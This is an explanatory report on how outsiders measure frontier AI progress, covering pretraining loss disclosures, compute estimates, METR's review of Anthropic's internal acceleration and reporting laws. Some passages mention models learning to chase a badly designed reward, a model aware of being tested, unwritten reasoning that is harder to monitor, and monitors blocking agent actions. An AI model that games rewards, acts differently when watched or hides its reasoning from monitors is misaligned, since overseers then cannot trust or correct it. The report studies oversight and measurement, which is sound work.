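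Test questions can also leak into the training data, as some did with GPT-3. A leak from one benchmark has a limited effect on ECI, and it may show up as a score far above the model's predicted score. If many public benchmarks leak at once, ECI will rise and no single score will look unusual.

METR keeps about 85% of its tasks private, and when it tests open-weight models through an outside provider, it requires that the provider retain no data. This makes it hard to memorise the answers, but developers can still prepare for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the task topics are public and that only 14 tasks fell in the range of one to four hours, which is where the horizons of the leading 2025 models lay. A developer that trained its model on similar problems, even without meaning to, could have raised the model's horizon considerably.

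## How well did outside estimates match the developers' own figures?

Outsiders have tracked the capability of leading models fairly well, but they overestimated the training compute of many recent Claude models, in one detailed case probably by a factor of three or more. Two disclosures from late 2026 allow this comparison. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied with Anthropic's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He also wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 FLOP, and that public estimates had typically been too high.

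### OpenAI's loss figures

Before each token of a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which measures how much probability went to the right ones:

**log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the actual next token)**

A model that predicted every token with certainty would score 0. Perplexity is e raised to the power of this score. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, equal to that of a choice between two equally likely tokens.

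| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.4 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.1 | 47% |

The last two columns are calculated from the second and assume natural logarithms, the usual choice in the field.

These differences look small, but Pachocki associates them with large changes in ability. GPT-3.5, at 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, and models below 0.8 have brought what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year before a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76 began to solve them. As Pachocki stresses, nobody could have predicted these abilities from the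 loss. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that this correlation doesn't prove lower loss caused the jump in mathematics, because almost everything about the models was improving at the same time.

The test text is a sample of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most. Private code is much less likely than a public benchmark to leak into the training data, but a developer could lower this loss by adding more code to its training mix, without improving the model much at anything else. Pachocki says that predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on, which is presumably why the series starts with GPT-3.5.

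OpenAI's disclosed loss figures support Epoch AI's earlier conclusion that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. Training methods had improved, so if OpenAI had put as much pretraining compute into GPT-5 as into GPT-4.5, GPT-5's loss should have been at least as low. The disclosure can't confirm Epoch AI's numbers, because OpenAI still hasn't published any compute figures for these models.

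### Did pretraining speed up in 2026?

METR analysed the data two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). It fitted a line with one bend to the losses, plotted against release dates, and left out an unreleased OpenAI model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio is uncertain, and 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10 times.

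The slower rate is an average of two very different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to GPT-4 in March 2023, then by less than 0.01 over the two years from GPT-4 to o3. The 2026 figures look dramatic partly because they follow this long plateau.

That plateau is central to the explanation in gw (2026), *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding better methods. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model codenamed Spud, from around March 2026, as combining the results of two years of research. OpenAI could then scale up these methods in several steps, with a large stock of chips that it hadn't yet used for pretraining. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have left time for another large run, which outsiders usually estimate takes three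 to four months. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the explanation that any alternative has to improve on.

OpenAI's account is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and less to AI automating the work, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

Any forecast depends on what caused the speedup. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI's released models, starting from GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761, would reach 0.70 in about five months at the new rate, but in almost three years at the old one. If gw is right, the new rate should fade once OpenAI has caught up. If AI is doing a growing share of the research, the new rate could persist or even increase.

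Some of the bend could also come from the measurement. According to thezvi, Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI trends, worried that the shape of the graph was an artefact. Others pointed to a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, while GPT-4o used a newer one, o200k, with a larger vocabulary. Tokens from a larger vocabulary tend to cover more text, so each one is harder to predict. If, for illustration, each new token covered 5% more of OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.86 on the old tokenizer, a clear improvement on GPT-4 instead of a near tie. OpenAI may have corrected for this, but if it didn't, the change of tokenizer explains part of the plateau.

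The tokenizer probably doesn't explain the fall in 2026, unless OpenAI changed it again. OpenAI also acknowledges that the test set is small, but all the models were tested on the same text, so much of the random error should cancel out when they are compared. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base model on the same code with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, which it said was about level with the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a second company has also reached a loss well below the old plateau, the improvement is less likely to come from some peculiarity of how OpenAI trains or tests its own models. thezvi thinks the fall could be an artefact but doubts it.

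Anthropic's loss curve can be compared with other companies' only by shape, because each company uses its own data and units (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). 机器之心 gives a loss of 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023, 0.295 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, is at 0.237, and an unreleased model from November is at 0.225. The article describes the curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, but the turn is much gentler than OpenAI's. Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview and by about 0.043 a year from there to the November model. Its rate of decline roughly doubled, while OpenAI's rose sevenfold.

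The article lists no models between February 2025 and April 2026, so a sudden drop may have occurred between those dates. But Anthropic's figures show no acceleration as large as OpenAI's, which fits gw's view that OpenAI was recovering from its own stall.

METR also noticed that the ECI hadn't accelerated as much. On December 5, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested this could be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing more tokens. Loss measures one prediction at a time, while many benchmarks let a model write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. If models improved in 2024 and 2025 mainly by learning to use those extra tokens, and in 2026 mainly through better pretraining, capability could have risen steadily while loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR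 calls this a hypothesis and published it as a note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its regular reports.

### The compute behind Claude

Anthropic's compute disclosure is a more direct test of outside estimates, though it gives an upper limit rather than a set of figures. Sam McCandlish clarified that the limit covers RL as well as pretraining, and that many of the models, including some that had advanced the frontier, used considerably less than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic had corrected outside beliefs about its models at least twice before, as the table shows.

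| Model | Outside belief or estimate | Anthropic's statement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Cost billions of dollars | Cost a few tens of millions | Far too high |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | A 10^26 FLOP model | Not a 10^26 FLOP model; cost a few tens of millions | Too high |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch AI) | None, since it came out in 2025 | Untested |
| Later Opus 4 models | 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Vladimir Nesov) | Most 2026 models were below 10^26 | Probably at least 3 times too high |
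| Claude Fable 5 | 3 × 10^26 FLOP (Nesov's working assumption) | None for this model | Open |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, corrected the cost estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to "a few $10M's", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO addresses Claude Sonnet rumors and puts Deepseek progress in perspective*. He also denied a rumour that Anthropic had used a larger secret model to write its training data. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Канал's *Anthropic створила ШІ, який "вміє думати" у рази дешевше за конкурентів* reports that Anthropic contacted Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who passed on the correction.

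A training run's cost gives a rough estimate of its compute. For example, $30 million buys about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, assuming 16-bit numbers, 40% utilisation and Nvidia H100s at $2.25 per hour, the price IBM assumed for its Granite model. On the same assumptions, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about $160 million. Anthropic may have used other chips at other prices, but the two statements about Claude 3.7 Sonnet are at least consistent with each other.

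Nesov's estimate for the Opus 4 models shows how an outsider can end up too high. He discussed it on LessWrong, in a thread about Anthropic's statement, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). He had inferred the size of the models partly from their prices, and that required assumptions about Anthropic's profit margin and about how efficiently its chips serve customers. He arrived at about 650 billion active parameters. He then assumed that Anthropic had trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 78 trillion tokens. The usual rule gives:

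6 × 650 billion × 78 trillion ≈ 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Anthropic's statement, he revised his guess to about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, or 27 trillion tokens:

6 × 450 billion × 27 trillion ≈ 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

The new compute estimate is about a quarter of the old one, though neither the change in model size nor the change in the ratio of tokens to parameters was extreme. A model 31% smaller gets 31% fewer tokens at the same ratio, and compute depends on both, so it falls by about half. Halving the ratio then halves it again. Nesov also now guesses that Anthropic trained with 16-bit numbers rather than 8-bit ones, as he had assumed. The revised figures aren't independent evidence for Anthropic's statement, since he chose them to fit it.

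The statement doesn't settle whether the largest models used less than 10^26 FLOP, because "most" allows for exceptions and Anthropic didn't name them. Nesov thinks the models below 10^26 probably include Opus 4.5 to 4.8 (though the statement covers only those released in 2026) and possibly Opus 5. He considers the statement consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, having used more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic's strongest public models may therefore exceed that threshold, but outsiders still can't tell by how much.

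Epoch AI did better than the individual rows suggest. It gave no figure for Claude Fable 5 and labelled its estimate for Opus 4 "Speculative", its least certain grade. However, the known errors for Claude models were all too high. Errors that mostly go in one direction can mislead readers even when a tracker is honest about its uncertainty, because someone who averages many estimates expects the high and low ones to cancel out.

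Kaplan's explanation is that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capability in recent years. 机器之心 reports his view that a developer could stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. It would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and RL. In IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*, McCandlish adds that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. That is a reason not to apply the same correction to every developer, and to doubt laws that rely on 10^26 FLOP alone. OpenAI, Google and xAI have published no comparable limit, so the estimates for GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Grok 4 remain untested.

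### How an error in compute changes the trends

An overestimate of compute can distort a growth rate, for example if a tracker gets the best model's compute right at the start of a two-year period but puts it three times too high at the end.

| | Estimated | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Compute growth over two years | 25 times | 8.3 times |
| Compute growth per year | 5 times | 2.9 times |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency per year | 6 times | 10.4 times |

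The threefold error built up over two years, so the yearly growth rate is wrong by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. The same error would make the yearly rate wrong by a factor of three if it were measured over one year, but only about 1.3 over four years. A recent mistake is therefore hard to see in a long trend, but it can make an estimate of the latest year's growth badly wrong.

The estimate of compute growth affects how much of the improvement in capability is attributed to compute, but not the measured capability itself. With Ho and colleagues' values for the benefit of extra compute and the yearly rise in capability, compute growth of 5 times a year would account for about half of the improvement, and growth of 2.9 times a year for about a third.

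Ho and colleagues published their estimate in 2025, before the models covered by Anthropic's statement existed, so this illustration doesn't mean the estimate should rise from 6 to 10.

Loss data can help with the same problem, because a lower loss at equal compute suggests better pretraining methods. Using the two companies' curves and his own assumptions, Nesov estimates that methods introduced in 2026 improved models about as much as tripling compute would. He reasons that if Fable 5 needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP without these methods, a model of the same quality would now need about 10^26. Both numbers are guesses, but outsiders had little basis for making such guesses before the disclosures.

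### What loss misses

Pretraining loss is measured before RL begins, so it can't show what RL adds. Kaplan set the losses beside AECI scores.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

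From GPT-4o to o3, capability rose by 22 points while loss fell by only 0.002. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on capability. A tracker who had only the loss figures would have seen almost no progress between GPT-4o and o3, and would have wrongly ranked GPT-4.5 above o3. The three Claude Sonnet models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

In 2026 the two measures have moved together more closely. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, Anthropic's loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and AECI rose from 169.9 to 179.4. Loss is most useful as a measure of pretraining, and Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after that stage.

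The AECI scores also provide a check on public capability tracking. Epoch AI's index scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1, while Anthropic scores them at 142.5 and 149. Anthropic's o3 score falls slightly outside Epoch AI's 90% interval, but both differences are small compared with the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. The two indexes share a method and probably many test results, so their close agreement is less impressive than agreement between independent measurements would be. Still, no outside estimate of Claude's compute has been nearly as close.

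AECI scores from different publications aren't directly comparable. Anthropic had earlier scored Fable 5 at 161, almost 9 points below the figure in Kaplan's chart, so the tests, the settings or the scale must have changed. Anthropic also tested its own models in their best internal configuration but OpenAI's in their public one, which favours Claude in comparisons between the two.

### Should developers use loss to set limits?

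Pachocki and Kaplan both want developers to be able to slow down, but they disagree about how much to rely on loss. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Kaplan named three drawbacks of a limit based on loss.

The effect of RL is the most obvious of them. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity doesn't measure the large gains from step-by-step reasoning.

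Kaplan's next objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse than it should. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Developers normally lower the loss near the end of pretraining by making smaller and smaller adjustments to the parameters, and they could change that schedule. They could also train partly on a different objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. These changes need not harm the finished model. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a worse figure does the developer almost no harm. To get a lower ECI score, however, a developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

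This objection applies much more strongly to a binding limit than to publication. A developer that only reports its loss has little reason to inflate it, and might prefer to look good. Outsiders can therefore trust the 2026 figures more than those developers might report under an agreement with consequences.

Kaplan's remaining concern is safety. If developers could no longer improve pretraining, they might train smaller base models much harder with RL. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue the score instead of the intended task. Kaplan supports this concern with automated alignment audits, in which a lower score means less misaligned behaviour. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, so the models with stronger pretraining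 behaved better.

Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan notes that Fable 5.2 may have behaved better because it was also the most aware of being tested. Models with a lower loss can also do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but argues that the models used as monitors can improve as well. His evidence doesn't show which danger is greater.

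Pachocki also cautioned that perplexity doesn't correspond to any task people care about, so a regulator couldn't tell from a limit of 0.70 what a model at that level could do. He added that developers use different test sets and training data. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the text in bytes and so removes the effect of the tokenizer. Developers would still have to agree on a text, and Microsoft could compare itself with OpenAI only because it had access to OpenAI's private code.

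Finally, even a perfect model couldn't predict all of a text, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but nobody knows what it is. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, the fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.76 would have removed about half of the avoidable error, compared with only about a quarter if the floor were 0.30. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten as models approach the floor, and each small drop in loss to then represent a larger gain in ability. A slower fall in loss in the future might therefore not mean that AI progress has slowed.

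## What do outsiders miss when the strongest models are not released?

When a developer doesn't release its strongest models, outsiders miss several months of its progress and can also miss a change in its pace. Developers often use a new model for their own research before they release it. The best evidence of what outsiders miss comes from METR, the nonprofit behind the time-horizon measure, which spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. On November 5, 2026, it reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had until October 2025.

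### What METR could see

METR worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. It asked whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of the change came from using AI to do AI research, and whether anything was likely to slow progress soon. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it received. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) The data included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring this kind of acceleration collected data for METR and commented on its analysis.

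Anthropic turned down a small number of METR's requests, and the interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models. METR's estimates therefore rest largely on numbers that Anthropic supplied. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from developers, although they do give it model access and free tokens.

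### Has Anthropic's progress doubled?

METR's main public measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that isn't public. Most of the staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but they disagreed and would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

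| Basis of the estimate | Current pace as a multiple of the earlier one |
|---|---|
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| AECI with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes the difference between the first two rows to its data on new models that Anthropic hadn't yet released. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty. The unreleased models have a larger effect on the shape of the trend. thezvi writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue for a single jump at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. He thinks the unreleased models' scores rule that out.

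A one-time jump in capability can look the same at first as a lasting increase in the rate of progress. Suppose an index normally rises by 10 points a year and then gains an extra 10 points all at once. By the end of that year it has risen by 20 points, just as it would have if the rate had doubled. After another year, the total rise would be 30 points if the jump was a one-off and 40 if the rate had doubled. Outsiders need the newest models' scores to tell the two cases apart, and those scores are missing from public charts.

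Even well-informed outsiders had expected a smaller speedup. According to thezvi, METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

The size of the speedup also depends on the baseline. METR's earlier period begins in about April 2024, when Epoch AI found that growth in its own index sped up. If both findings are right, Anthropic's recent speedup came on top of an industry-wide one. But METR warns that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case part of the doubling is a recovery. AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it could overstate progress on other work. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and that AECI had sometimes understated the growth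 in real-world impact.

### The delay between training and release

A tracker could date a model by when its training ended, when staff began using it, when outside testers got access, or when customers got access. Public charts usually use the customer access date because it is often the only one outsiders know.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports when three of the unreleased models in METR's report finished training: "Model 2" in July, "Model 3" in August or September, and "Model 4" in September or October. When METR published its report on November 5, Model 2 had been missing from release-date charts for at least three months. Anthropic's staff were already telling METR how much the company's best internal model helped them. METR's data also included an unreleased model from 2022, so some models may never appear on a public chart.

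Anthropic's pretraining losses suggest a gap of similar length. On the curve Kaplan published, the unreleased November model had a loss 0.012 lower than Fable 5.2, the strongest released model. At the recent rate of decline, that is about three months of progress.

Outside testing can add a further delay. METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited period in March 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR's time-horizon estimate became public only in May.

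A chart of model scores by release date shows the right growth rate, only late, if the delay between training and release stays constant. The rate is wrong if the delay changes. For example, suppose a developer finishes two models 12 months apart and the second scores 15 points higher. If the developer holds the second model longer before release, the chart spreads the 15-point gain over more than 12 months, so growth looks slower than it was.

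| Delay for the first model | Delay for the second model | Time between releases | Apparent growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 12 months | 15 points |
| 1 month | 7 months | 18 months | 10 points |
| 7 months | 1 month | 6 months | 30 points |

The training is the same in every row, but the apparent rate varies by a factor of three. Release delays might change like this if a developer held one model back for extra safety tests, or because it lacked the chips to serve customers, and then rushed the next one out to answer a competitor.

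The error shrinks over longer periods. If the two models were five years apart, the same six-month changes in delay would alter the growth rate by only about 10%. Release dates are therefore good enough for long-run trends but risky for claims about the past year. For example, METR's analysis of OpenAI's pretraining losses used release dates to measure a sharp change in 2026. If OpenAI shortened its delays that year, its training methods improved less abruptly than the chart suggests.

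Even users of a released model don't see everything the developer can do with it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, says that AI companies apply 10,000 times as much computing power to their models as the public does. That figure is loose, but a company that runs thousands of agents on one problem may well get results that a paying customer can't reproduce.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

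METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Extra compute still contributes to Anthropic's progress, but it could explain the faster pace only if its growth had also sped up. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research, although it thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025.

According to METR's central figures, Anthropic now progresses at 2.0 times its old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the rate without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

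Researchers still direct the work. They told METR that AI speeds them up mainly as an assistant, and METR understands that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Even so, staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considers these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal Slack polls that staff put little effort into. Speeding up individuals also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

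Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, shows how a twelvefold gain for individuals could fit with a doubling for the company. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted report. Her argument starts from the fact that progress comes from both better methods and more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. For example, if each had supplied half of the progress, methods would have to improve three times as fast:

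**old pace: 1 + 1 = 2; new pace: 3 + 1 = 4**

Cotra allows for a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods also takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. In the simple model she uses, the two matter equally:

**rate of discovery ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)**

With the same experiment compute, tripling the rate takes nine times as much labour and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so each new improvement takes more work.

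The result is close to the 12 that staff reported, but this is weaker support than it looks because the result depends on equal weights, which Cotra chose for simplicity. If labour mattered twice as much as experiment compute, tripling the rate would take only about five times as much labour.

### What did Anthropic redact?

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

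The missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, METR's reasons for thinking that AI now causes most of the acceleration, and more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Readers can examine the trend in AECI scores but must take the 80% figure largely on trust.

The bottlenecks matter most to forecasters, because they determine whether the faster pace can continue. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute, data or new ideas would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it isn't confident in that conclusion.

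Anthropic told METR that it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained further in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he said the causes of the speedup were commercially sensitive, and that revealing them could give others "a roadmap" and so increase the risks that worry METR.

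This is a good reason to hide a description of a new training method, but a weaker one to hide a growth rate, from which a competitor could learn that something worked but not how to copy it. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted evidence was of each kind. A month later, Anthropic published its loss curve, including a point for an unreleased model, which suggests that it considers some internal measurements safe to share.

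METR wrote that the report does not make the evidence transparent, and that the public "has to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal". Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Outside experts might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but they can't find out without access to it.

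On October 15, while the assessment was under way, Anthropic announced a separate arrangement that gives METR broader access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and its own practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what they cover. These terms should make excessive redaction more embarrassing for Anthropic, but the company still chooses its evaluators.

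### What companies report about themselves

Anthropic had begun publishing its own figures before METR finished. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its compute.

The best-known result is that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3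 or above, and none was at AL5. Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* notes that the 90% includes the 26% that Claude led.

Anthropic based the measure on Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models as raters. Using models lets the company cover far more work than human raters could read, but a Claude model may rate Claude's work too generously or too harshly. Anthropic believes any frontier developer could produce the same measure from its own records, with a third party to validate it. Without that validation, outsiders can't check the ratings, because they can't see the records.

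In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before the agent could carry it out. It made more than a billion decisions that month and blocked the action in over 20,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards, flagging about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passing about 50 of them to people. These figures describe the amount of monitoring but can't show how many harmful actions it missed.

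For the third measure, Anthropic reported that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research went to safety work in the week of July 13 to 20. The share was about 12% for research that AI carried out itself. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* reports that Anthropic considers these figures conservative, because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. But a single week may not be typical, and the percentages don't show the total amount of compute. A developer could double its safety compute while the share fell, if the rest of its research grew faster.

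Google DeepMind gave a calmer account in October 2026, saying it had found no significant speedup in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, though one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. The company attributed that score to more compute and organisational investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

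### Do these accounts conflict?

The clearest disagreement is between METR and Anthropic's public reporting. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August Risk Report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. METR saw both the public report and a private version, and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration overall.

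METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but METR thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had warned in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra describes this threshold as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. She believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

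Part of this dispute comes from the two sides using different baselines. METR's central estimate is that progress is twice as fast as it was. On the earlier calculation, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as it was, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2.0 / 1.2). Anthropic's pace could therefore have doubled even if AI alone contributed less than a doubling. The estimates are so uncertain that the same evidence could put the company on either side of the threshold.

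Claude's 26% share is even harder to compare with a growth rate. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the company would finish in 74% of the time, or about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude also helps with most of the remaining work, or lower because staff spend time supervising it. The share could also rise quickly if Claude took over many routine tasks that had little effect on progress.

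Google DeepMind's 88% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so the same company could probably report both. Google DeepMind counted code changes that needed a person to steer or contribute. Anthropic rated all AI research work, and even the work that Claude "led" had a human supervisor.

The difference between a steady index and a doubled pace is more likely to be real. METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from other developers, as one would expect if Anthropic had sped up more than its competitors. But Google DeepMind's index may use different tests, and the company's account has since become less clear. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. He may have meant very recent progress, or used the term more loosely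 than the October report did. Nobody outside Google DeepMind has published an assessment of its internal data like METR's, so the public has to rely on the company's own statements.

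## What do existing laws make developers report?

None of the main laws in Europe and the United States makes developers tell the public how much compute they used to train a model. The European Union requires developers to record that figure, but only regulators can ask for it. The American state laws mainly require companies to explain how they manage severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach, in which developers write and publish safety frameworks. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

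| Law | Models it covers | What only officials receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models, with extra duties above 10^25 FLOP | Training compute, training time, energy use and model size | Summary of training data |
| California SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
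| California AB 2013 | Generative AI of any size | Nothing | Summary of training data |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports | Safety framework and a report on each new model |
| Illinois SB 315 (mostly from 2028) | Above 10^26 FLOP | Incident reports and full audit reports | Safety framework, a report on each new model and an audit summary |

### The European Union's AI Act

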